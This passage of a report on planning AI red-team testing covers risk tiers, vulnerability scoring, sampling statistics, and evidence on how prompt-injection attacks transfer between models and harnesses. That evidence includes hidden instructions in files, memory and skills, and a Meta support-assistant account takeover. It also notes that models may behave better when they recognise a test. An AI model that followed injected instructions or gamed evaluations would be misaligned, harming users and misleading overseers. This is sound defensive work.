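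If Meta carried out 20,000 reviews a year and fully automated 90% of them, an error rate of 1% would affect 180 products. The old reviewers made mistakes too, and nobody has published an error rate for them or for the automated system, so outsiders can't tell whether the change has made Meta's products more dangerous. The design's obvious weakness is that a product team can decide that nobody else needs to review its product. A company can automate the sorting without giving the product team that decision.

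### Can tiers rank products in the wrong order?

Many organisations set tiers with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

Take a matrix with two rows and two columns. A likelihood above 50% counts as high, and so does a loss above $5 million. A product is high-risk if both are high, medium if one is and low if neither is. The matrix would rate these three products as follows:

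| Product | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Rating | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $1 million | Medium | $650,000 |
| B | 35% | $4 million | Low | $1,400,000 |
| C | 10% | $6.5 million | Medium | $650,000 |

Product B has more than twice the average loss of either of the others but gets the lowest rating. A team that could test only one product would do better choosing at random than using the matrix, because a random choice would cover an average loss of $900,000, compared with $650,000 for the product the matrix rates highest. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where the more likely losses are smaller. This pattern is plausible for AI products, since engineers tend to take more care with an agent that can spend millions than with a tool that tidies notes.

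Cox also found that matrices give the same rating to very different risks, and that ratings are a poor basis for dividing a budget because they leave out what each remedy costs and achieves.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that much of the trouble comes from badly drawn categories. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposes bands that rise by a constant factor. For example, one severity band might run from $10,000 to $100,000 and the next from $100,000 to $1 million, with likelihood bands that also rise by a factor of ten. The bands on each side are numbered in order, and a product's score is the sum of its two band numbers. Products whose scores differ by one point can still be ranked in the wrong order, but a product that scores two points more than another always has at least as large an average loss.

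The other defence is that a matrix helps with a first sort and gets people to discuss the same question. In practice, the alternative is often a manager's unrecorded hunch. Cox himself concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, not that they should abandon them.

The company's four questions avoid the error in the table because they ignore likelihood, but they still group different risks together. The high tier could contain one agent that might lose $5 million and another that might lose $500,000, and both would get 40 days. Tiers work well enough for setting a minimum amount of testing. The team should use the value of a test per day to divide the remaining days or to settle a case near the boundary between tiers.

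### Products in the wrong tier

The tool that tidies meeting notes starts in the low tier. It reads confidential notes, but it can't send anything and receives no text from outsiders. In March, its developers let it email the notes to everyone who attended. In May, they let it read the inbox of whoever called the meeting, so it could find the agenda. Neither update looked important, and nobody filled in the questionnaire again. But the answers to questions 1 and 3 have changed from no to yes, and the answer to question 2 was already yes, so the tool now belongs in the high tier.

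A questionnaire should cover an assistant's permissions, because one ordinary-looking permission can allow serious harm. In 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker asked the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit* reports that Meta blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the address belonged to the account. The attack would not have worked on an assistant that could only explain how to recover an account. It is unclear what kind of risk review the assistant had gone through, so the attack is weak evidence about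 Meta's automated reviews.

The simplest protection is to connect the inventory to the system that grants permissions. When the notes tool needs access to an inbox, its owner then has to answer the four questions again before the system grants it. New permissions are one of several changes that should move a deployment up a tier or invalidate an old test result.

A large number of users causes a different problem. Suppose the company releases a free tool that writes birthday messages, and 100 million people use it. The tool can't take actions or read private data, but outsiders type into it, so it goes in the medium tier with a chatbot that answers a few thousand questions about warranties. A flaw that cost each user five cents would do $5 million of damage, as much as the flaw in the payment agent. If the tool wrote something seriously harmful to one user in a million, 100 people would receive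 it.

The EU's list of purposes would not cover this tool, but the bank regulators' idea of exposure would. The company could add a fifth question about the number of users and move any deployment with more than a million up one tier. The experts should then spend their 40 days on rare failures and on leaks that victims never notice, rather than on flaws that users would report anyway. If one message in 1,000 were insulting, for example, thousands of complaints would arrive in the first week.

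Some products are in the wrong tier because their owners want them there. A medium-tier product gets an average of just over three days of expert attention a year, while a high-tier one gets 40 days and perhaps a delayed launch. A manager can get the lighter treatment without lying. For example, Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original instructions. The owner of an agent like that could honestly answer yes or no when asked whether it acts "without a person approving each action", and answering no could keep it in the medium tier.

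The same opportunity exists under the EU rules. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that providers are responsible for describing the intended purpose that determines a system's class. A company may describe its tool as one for "organising applications" in the hope of avoiding the duties that come with one for "ranking applicants".

Better questions leave less room for evasion. "Does the software have permission to send email?" has one correct answer, and the company can get it from its access records without asking the owner. Where only the owner knows, "not sure" should count as yes. Someone outside the product team can check the other answers against the product itself in minutes, while even a light engagement takes two days. Microsoft's criteria also make evasion harder by requiring a team to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

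### When the top tier outgrows the team

Even honest answers can put too many products in the high tier. Each product moved up from the medium tier needs about 37 more days of the red team's time a year, so the 80 spare days would cover two such moves but not a third. If the company turned ten of its customer assistants into agents that could issue refunds and change orders, the high tier would grow from 12 products to 22 and need 880 days by itself.

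A rule that treats every agent as exceptional will stop working once agents are common, which could easily happen. More than 30% of the cases that Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received in the year to June 2026 involved agents or other forms of autonomy.

Narrowing the definition of the high tier to bring it back to 12 products makes sense if the old definition caught products that can't do much harm. If the only reason is a shortage of testers, the change hides the shortage, and the products that drop out are as dangerous as before. It is better to leave them in the high tier and mark their tests as overdue, so that whoever approves the next launch can see the backlog.

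The company could also give each high-tier product 20 days instead of 40, or a full test every two years. Either would cut the programme to about 650 days, but the team would miss more flaws or find them later. The company could hire help, as Microsoft has done with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. Or it could have the experts help identify the main risks and the developers build the tests, as happened with Copilot Cowork. That uses fewer expert days, but the developers end up examining their own work.

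If none of this is enough, the team has to choose between products that could all do serious harm. The team can't use their tier to decide, but some of them will be much more likely than others to have a serious flaw.

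## Predicting which deployments are weak

Suppose two agents in the high tier could each cost the company $5 million, and the red team has 40 days left for one of them. The older agent pays invoices that employees have already approved, and nobody has changed it for two years. The newer one went live last month and reads invoices straight from suppliers' emails. Since the possible harm is the same, the choice depends on p, the chance that an agent has a serious flaw the company doesn't know about. If p is 0.1 for the older agent and 0.4 for the newer one, and everything else is equal, the 40 days are worth four times as much on the newer one.

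People easily mistake a frightening failure for a likely one. Computer security teams have had to separate the two, because they know of far more vulnerabilities (published flaws in particular pieces of software) than they can repair. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which typically repaired only about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month.

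### One vulnerability, three answers

Suppose the company's assistants let customers upload files, and the software that converts those files has a published vulnerability. Anyone who uploads a specially made file can take complete control of the server, without a password or any help from an employee. Researchers have published a working demonstration, but nobody has reported a real attack.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, describe as the most widely accepted, the basic score usually adds two parts:

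Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst picks each value from a short list in the standard, and this vulnerability gets the worst value for each. Its exploitability, meaning how easy an attack would be, is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.9. The total is 9.8, which counts as critical. The score doesn't include how likely anyone is to try an attack.

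The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses facts such as the software's maker, the age of the vulnerability and whether attack code is available, and it updates its estimates daily. Hellsten and colleagues extend these estimates to a year by assuming that the 30-day chance stays the same, so an estimate of 2% becomes 1 − 0.98^(365/30), or about 22%.

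Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an instruction. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An analyst judges whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, whether they could automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how badly this would affect the organisation's work and the public. Here the answers "only a public demonstration", "yes", "total" and, say, "medium" lead to the label "Track*", which means repairing the software on the normal schedule while watching for changes.

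A week later, criminals start using the attack. The EPSS figures in this table are invented.

| System | Question | Before the attacks | After the attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is it? | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| EPSS | How likely is an attempt within 30 days? | 2% | 60% |
| SSVC | What should the organisation do? | Track*: repair on the normal schedule | Act: repair as soon as possible |

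A team using only the basic CVSS score would have treated this vulnerability and thousands of others as emergencies from the start. Cisco Talos' *less panic patching more precision* suggests that a vulnerability with a high CVSS score and a very low EPSS estimate can probably be patched after one with a medium CVSS score and an EPSS estimate of 0.7.

### How much effort prediction saves

Jacobs and colleagues tested the third version of EPSS on the vulnerabilities that existed on 1 December 2022. They compared different rules for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix, and counted how many of those exploited over the next 30 days a company would have fixed under each rule.

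| Rule for choosing repairs | Share of all vulnerabilities repaired | Share of exploited ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| The top EPSS scores, up to about 15% of the list | 15% | 90.4% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | 15% | 33.5% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |

A company using EPSS would have caught the same 82% of exploited vulnerabilities with an eighth of the work. The returns also diminish quickly. Doubling the effort from 3.5% to 7.3% caught another 14% of the exploited vulnerabilities, and doubling it again caught only another 8%.

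Later versions of EPSS kept the advantage. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a company that repaired every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would repair 50.7% of all vulnerabilities and catch about three quarters of the exploited ones, but only 6% of its repairs would be for exploited vulnerabilities. Using EPSS, it could catch about as many by repairing 6% of all vulnerabilities, and nearly half of its repairs would be for exploited ones. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further improvement in June 2026, from 0.514 to 0.633 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.

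These results come from people who build EPSS, and Empirical Security sells services based on it. Koscinski and colleagues, who did not build it, examined 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found that, of those later added to CISA's list of exploited ones, fewer than 20% had received an EPSS estimate above 0.5 before being added. But 0.5 is a high threshold when most vulnerabilities are never exploited, and the rule that caught 82% in the earlier test used 0.088. A more serious problem, which Hellsten and colleagues highlight in their summary of the study, is that more than 22% had no EPSS estimate at all before attackers used them.

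Koscinski and colleagues also compared four scoring systems and found that only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the systems measure different things. But a company that chooses a system just because it is popular can't expect the same priorities as another system would give.

A red team can also estimate severity and likelihood separately, but it can't look up p in a similar database. EPSS predicts attacks on published flaws, while the red team needs to know where undiscovered flaws are. Software testing and government inspections provide better evidence for that.

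### Does targeting find more trouble?

Faults in ordinary software tend to cluster. *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems* (Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell, 2005) studied two industrial systems, one through 17 releases and the other through nine. Before each release, a statistical model ranked the files by expected number of faults, using features such as each file's length, past faults and changes. The top 20% of files contained between 71% and 92% of the faults later detected, with an average of 83%.

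Part of that success came from picking long files, which have more room for faults and take longer to check. When the researchers ranked one system's files by expected faults per line instead, the top 20% contained 62% of its faults but far less code than the original top 20%. A red team should also allow for size, because a complicated agent may have more flaws than a simple chatbot and still yield fewer per day of testing. The top 20% of files picked by a highly simplified version of the model contained nearly three quarters of the faults. That is encouraging for a small team, which is more likely to maintain a short checklist than a statistical model.

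*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) measured how much harm inspections prevent, rather than how many faults they find. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had chosen some inspections at random from a list of workplaces with high injury rates, so the researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and concluded that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead.

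The machine-learning rule targeted the workplaces where an inspection would change the most, which were not necessarily those with the worst records. A red team should likewise rank products by the full value of a test, not by p alone.

Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, predicted which US facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. In their simulation, inspecting the facilities with the highest predicted risk detected over seven times as many violations as the existing practice. A more realistic plan, which kept to each state's inspection budget and gave every facility some chance of a visit, detected only twice as many, but that is still a large improvement for the same number of inspections.

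None of these studies involved AI products, and all had far more data than a red team with 200 deployments. They support targeting in general, but the team can't use them to estimate its own gain.

### What carries over between products

If 28 assistants use the same base model, a successful attack on one is a reason to suspect the others. The more of the weakness that comes from the model, the stronger that reason is.

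*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 by combining five models with four harnesses. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and manages its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The researchers added attacks, such as an instruction hidden in an uploaded document, to 76 ordinary office tasks to make 328 cases. Each of the 20 pairings ran every case once, and software checked the records for unsafe actions defined in advance. The table shows the share of runs that were unsafe, excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs with no sign that the agent had encountered the attack or defended against it.

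| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91% | 83% | 84% | 94% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65% | 61% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58% | 58% | 61% | 64% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the pairing of model and harness. No harness was safest with every model, and moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro from OpenClaw to Codex raised its unsafe share by 11 percentage points, while the same move barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the model mattered more than the harness. The models ranged from 60% to 91% when averaged over the harnesses, while the harnesses ranged only from 73% to 79% when averaged over the models. The red team can therefore use the model for a first guess about p, but it shouldn't assume that a test result from one harness will hold in another.

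We can infer little about finished products from the percentages because the tests included no extra defences. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance, since each case ran only once per pairing.

Researchers have used two large public competitions to study whether an individual attack that works on one model also works on others. In the first, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports over 60,000 successes across 22 models and 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical assistant disclosing another patient's records. When the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, attacks that had beaten well-defended models tended to carry over best. Models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses.

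Some attacks also worked across tasks. One template, in which an attacker changes only the few words describing the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A red team that finds such a template in one product should try it on the others that same week.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, which measured the difference between strong and weak models. It covered 13 models and 41 scenarios, and an attack generally had to do harm and stay hidden from the user. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and reran them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude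 Opus 4.5.

These figures may exaggerate how easily attacks spread, because participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next. But a failed rerun is weak evidence of safety, since many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model the attacks had originally beaten. The best tactics also differed between agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen, and only one tactic ranked among the top three for more than one type of agent.

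The competitions used simulated products, and Microsoft's experience with real ones suggests more caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks developed against a model alone may fail against the finished product, and that products with the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. Their team tested one model that usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the same request on an image. A product using that model would have this weakness only if it let customers send images.

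### Test the shared part once, then the additions

The sensible compromise is to test what the deployments share once and deeply, then test what each product adds. The shared parts include the model, the harness, the standard instructions and filters, and any common tools. The additions include a product's own data, permissions, instructions and types of input.

With the engagement lengths used so far, a standard test of each of n products takes 10n days. One deep test of the shared part followed by a light test of each product takes 40 + 2n days. The two plans take the same time for five products, and the second is faster for more than five. The second plan also gives the team 40 uninterrupted days for attacks that need several steps. With separate tests, the team would spend many of its days trying the same things on the same software.

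The team should run the deep test on a working product, since testing the bare model would miss the harness. The best choice is usually the product with the most permissions and types of input, because it exposes more of the shared software.

Three of the company's 50 customer-facing assistants are in the high tier and will get a deep engagement every year regardless. Standard engagements for the other 47 would take 470 days, spread over three years. Suppose 28 of the 47 share one model and harness, 12 share a different model and harness, and seven come from outside suppliers and share nothing. Ten of the 40 that share a model and harness also have a risky addition, such as access to customers' addresses.

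| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| A deep test of each of the two shared pairings | 80 |
| Standard tests of the 10 assistants with risky additions | 100 |
| Light tests of the other 30 that share a pairing | 60 |
| Standard tests of the seven from outside suppliers | 70 |
| Total | 310 |

At the current rate of about 157 days a year, the team could finish in two years instead of three. If a high-tier assistant uses one of the two pairings, its yearly engagement could also serve as the shared test, which would save another 40 days.

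Under this plan, if the team misses a flaw during the deep test, the mistake affects up to 28 assistants, whereas if separate testers examined each assistant, one of them might notice it. Giving the light tests to people who didn't take part in the deep one would reduce some of this risk. Because similar assistants can share flaws, testing 28 of them also provides less evidence than testing 28 unrelated ones, which matters when choosing the size of a random sample.

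When the deep test finds a weakness, the team should check every assistant with the same pairing for it and record each result separately. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and each product where it appears as a distinct vulnerability. For example, the class could be "follows instructions hidden in uploaded files." One assistant's owner might solve the problem by refusing uploads, while another, whose customers need to send documents, might have to remove the assistant's access to private data.

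### Clues available before testing

To pick out the ten assistants with risky additions, the team needs facts it can learn without testing. Four are especially useful.

| Feature | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Can outsiders supply text, files, images or web pages? | An attacker needs a way in |
| Private data | Can it read anything an outsider shouldn't see? | A successful trick can become a leak |
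| Power to act | Can it send, spend, delete or change anything? | A successful trick can do damage directly |
| Novelty | Is the model, harness, tool or type of input new to the company? | Nobody has had time to find its weaknesses |

The tier questionnaire already covers the first three, so the inventory should contain the answers. Using them again partly counts the same thing twice. Private data raises p, the chance of a serious flaw, only because fooling an assistant that has no private data and can't take actions is rarely serious. It doesn't make the assistant easier to fool. When the team estimates L, it should therefore ask how large the loss would be given a serious flaw, without adding a second penalty just because private data is present.

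The evidence on untrusted input is strong but not entirely consistent. In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. In the AgentS4D tests, attacks in the user's own message and the other attacks both succeeded roughly 76% of the time. The results may differ because AgentS4D placed the direct attacks inside otherwise ordinary work requests.

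AgentS4D found large differences between attack routes. Attacks planted in an agent's long-term memory succeeded 92% of the time, those in skills (add-on packages of instructions) 87%, and those in uploaded files 65%. The test cases differed between routes, so these rates don't give a reliable ranking, but an assistant that has just gained memory or third-party skills deserves a closer look.

Model capability is a poor substitute for any of these clues. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, and with 13 models the link could easily have been chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that larger models in one family followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to misuse. If an owner says an assistant is safe because it runs on the newest model, that is mostly a reason to count the assistant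 as novel.

Over time, the team can use its own results to turn the clues into estimates of p. Suppose it has completed 40 standard engagements in two years, each with a detection probability of 0.5. The team divides the share of engagements with a serious finding by 0.5, because these engagements miss half of the products with a serious flaw.

| Risky features | Tests | Tests with a serious finding | Share | Estimated p |
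|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 10 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Two | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| Three | 10 | 4 | 40% | 80% |

The order in this invented table is plausible, but one new result could change the estimates a lot. One more finding in the top row would double its estimate to 40%. The team should use the estimates as a starting point and revise them as new results come in.

### Findings come from where people looked

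Past findings can also mislead a team that tests some kinds of deployment more than others, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. Suppose 50 assistants and 50 internal tools are equally weak, with ten serious flaws in each group. The team tests 40 of the assistants and five of the tools, and each test has a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw. On average, the team will find four flaws in the assistants and half a flaw in the tools. Someone who counts findings will conclude that assistants are eight times as dangerous and may move even more tests to them the next year, when the new count will seem to confirm the decision.

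EPSS has a version of this problem. Jacobs and colleagues explain that their sensors mostly detect attacks they have been programmed to recognise. The sensors usually sit on equipment facing the public internet and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial machinery. Hellsten and colleagues attribute the very low EPSS estimates for peripheral industrial devices, such as those in power substations, to a lack of interest from criminals, who would struggle to profit from attacking them. A defender therefore needs to know whether a low estimate means that attackers stay away or that nobody would see them.

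This problem affects some studies of targeting more than others. Ostrand and colleagues could count only the faults that people detected, and Hino and colleagues could learn only from facilities that inspectors had visited. Johnson and colleagues were less exposed because OSHA chose workplaces to inspect at random, although only from its high-injury list.

User complaints won't reliably show which deployments are weak. In AgentS4D, the agent still completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so a satisfied user may not know that the assistant has also sent a file to a stranger. An internal tool with no complaints and no findings may be safe, or nobody may have attacked it.

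The team can correct part of the error by recording every test, including clean results and days spent, and comparing the share that found something among tests of the same depth. In the example, that share would average 10% for both groups. But with only five tests of internal tools, the team would most likely see either no findings or one, for a rate of 0% or 20%. If it chose those five because their owners seemed worried, it could infer little about the other 45 even from an accurate rate.

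## Random samples: what they show about the untested

If a red team picks five internal tools at random, instead of the five with the most worried owners, its test results are also evidence about the tools it doesn't test. In a random sample, chance decides which tools the team tests, and the team knows the odds in advance.

A red team samples attempts when it attacks one deployment many times, and it samples deployments when it picks a few products from its portfolio. A thousand failed attacks on a tool that tidies meeting notes are good evidence about that tool, but no evidence about a tool that drafts job adverts. One attack on each of 100 tools might reveal a weakness that most of them share, but would probably miss one that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

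### Attempts on one deployment

Suppose software sends 520 hostile prompts to a customer assistant, and none produces a harmful answer. The assistant may be safe, or the team may have been lucky. If each attempt has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that one attempt is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent attempts are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The team can work out how large p would have to be for a clean run to need unusual luck, say a 5% chance:

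(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After n clean attempts, the team can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 attempts that is 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. "95% confident" means that an assistant with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how suspicious the team was before the test.

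*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates how well test suites of different sizes detect harms. AdvBench, a well-known public collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
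| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If 520 random attempts produce no harm, that is strong evidence against a harm rate of one in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. For the free tool that writes birthday messages for 100 million people, the team would need three million attempts with no seriously harmful message to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. A person or a program would have to judge every one of those messages.

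A random sample can be mildly reassuring even if it contains a failure. If the team is deciding whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower figure, because a rate of 1% would produce about five. But a reproducible failure also proves that the assistant is capable of that harm, and if the harm is catastrophic, that may be all the company needs to know.

### Attempts that resemble one another

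The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Prompts in a test suite often aren't. People write a few templates and vary the wording, so an assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the rough number of independent prompts they are equivalent to. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and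 recommends a statistical model of the correlation for formal reports.

Repeating a prompt creates the same difficulty. Anthropic's published notes on its Claude 2 model reported four failures among 328 prompts, but as Kaur points out, the company had collected five answers to each prompt. The share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful would have been more useful, because users receive answers, but readers can't work it out from the four failures. In one of the four cases, about half of the answers were bad.

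A team still has reason to repeat prompts, because a model may refuse a request several times and then comply. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four older models the same set of about 90 prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times each. With more tries, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts. The estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 tries per prompt, a useful guide to when a team can stop repeating prompts and write new ones.

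The counts also depended on the definition of failure. Under the strictest definition, which included only harmful answers, Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS 20B. When Broadwater also counted answers that should have been refusals, Gemma 3N failed 11 times as often. A team should therefore define failure before it starts counting.

The rule also assumes that test prompts resemble those the deployment will receive. Kaur compared two popular test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is expected, since most users aren't attempting an attack. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The limit of 0.57% holds only for prompts like the 520 in the test. If all 520 were typed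 in English, the team has learned very little about instructions hidden in an uploaded invoice written in Polish.

### What one good attack is worth

The team doesn't need thousands of prompts to answer every question. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. The answer depends on how often the test produces harm if the system is unsafe and how often it does so if the system is acceptable. The further apart these two rates are, the more a clean result should change the tester's mind.

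In the table, the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is unsafe. Kaur chose the rates to illustrate the method and did not measure them. An expert campaign is a whole attack in which the tester adapts to each response.

| Clean test | Harm rate if unsafe | Harm rate if acceptable | Chance the assistant is unsafe after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 stored prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 44% |
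| One expert campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One expert campaign that breaks almost everything | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Five campaigns that break almost everything | 90% each | 85% each | 12% |

In the second row, the clean result multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, which turns even odds into odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. Producing the same change would take about 4,400 stored prompts. The third campaign also has a 90% success rate against unsafe systems, but a clean result from it is weak evidence of safety because the attack usually succeeds against acceptable systems too. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a test.

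An expert who sends 100 messages during a campaign counts as making one attempt, because each message depended on the answers to the earlier ones. A second attempt counts only if a different tester starts again without having seen the first tester's notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the method in the tester's favour is to count each message separately.

The team also needs some basis for the 90%. It could try the campaign on a system it knows is unsafe, such as a copy of the assistant with a deliberate flaw. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to establish, since the team would first have to know that a system is acceptable. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a good estimate from the copy will make a clean result on the real product look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

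### Drawing deployments by lot

Suppose the team wants to know whether serious flaws are common among the company's 140 internal tools. It can use discovery sampling, an auditing method in which the sample is large enough that it will probably include at least one example of any problem common enough to matter.

The company first has to decide what "common enough to matter" means. Say it would want to know if at least seven of the 140 tools, or 5%, had a serious flaw. If exactly seven do, the first tool drawn has a 133 in 140 chance of being sound. If it is sound, the second has a 132 in 139 chance, because one sound tool has left the pool. For a sample of n tools, the calculation continues like this:

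chance of missing all seven = 133/140 × 132/139 × … × (134 − n)/(141 − n)

If seven of the 140 tools have a serious flaw, a random sample of 47 has a 5.3% chance of missing all seven, and a sample of 48 has a 4.9% chance. So if the team tests 48 tools and all are sound, it can be 95% confident that no more than six of the 140 have a serious flaw. The rule of three would have given a sample of 60, because it assumes an unlimited supply of tools, whereas here the team tests about a third of them.

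The calculation so far assumes that a test always finds a flaw if there is one. If a light, two-day test catches an existing flaw only half the time, the team needs to sample about twice as many tools.

| Flawed tools among the 140 | Sample needed if tests find every flaw | Sample needed if tests find half |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 | 53 |
| 7 | 48 | 97 |
| 3 | 88 | No sample is large enough |

In the last row, testing all 140 tools would still leave a 12.5% chance of missing all three flaws. In the earlier example of the internal summariser, the test was even weaker, with a detection probability of 0.3. At that rate, if seven tools were flawed, the team would have an 8% chance of finding nothing even after testing every tool. Beyond a certain point, the team can learn more only by improving its tests.

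Light tests of 97 tools would take 194 person-days, nearly a quarter of the team's year. The company's current plan has only 20 spot checks a year for its low tier of 128 internal tools. Even if those checks never missed a flaw, 20 clean results would let the team conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 17 tools in the tier are flawed. If the checks find half the flaws, that limit rises to about 35, more than a quarter of the tier. Twenty spot checks are enough to notice widespread problems, but not to conclude that the low tier is safe.

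Once the sample reveals a flaw, the team needs to estimate how many others exist. Four findings in 48 tests would suggest that about 8% of the tools have a flaw that the test can detect. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 2% to 20%. If the tests miss half the flaws, the team should double all three figures.

These numbers hold only if the draw is random. The team should have software pick from the full inventory and save the list of picks before contacting anyone. If the team lets a busy owner postpone and tests a more convenient tool instead, it may be skipping the products whose owners have something to hide. The results don't cover tools missing from the inventory, since those can't be drawn.

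### When tools share a flaw

Testing similar tools together can save time, because a tester who has learned how one works can move quickly to the next. Suppose the 140 tools fall into 14 families of ten, and the tools in each family share a model and a harness. The team picks five families at random and tests all 50 tools in them.

The design effect applies here too, with families of tools in place of families of prompts. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 50 tools give about as much information as 26 drawn separately. In the table above, a sample of 26 can rule out only 14 or more flawed tools, compared with seven or more for a sample of 48. If ρ is 1, so that every tool in a family has the same result, the 50 tests give only as much information as five.

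Suppose, as an extreme case, that one family has a flaw in its shared software that makes all ten of its tools vulnerable, and the other 130 tools are sound. A team that picks five of the 14 families has a 36% chance of including the bad one. A team that draws 50 tools separately from the whole list has a 99% chance of including at least one of the ten vulnerable tools.

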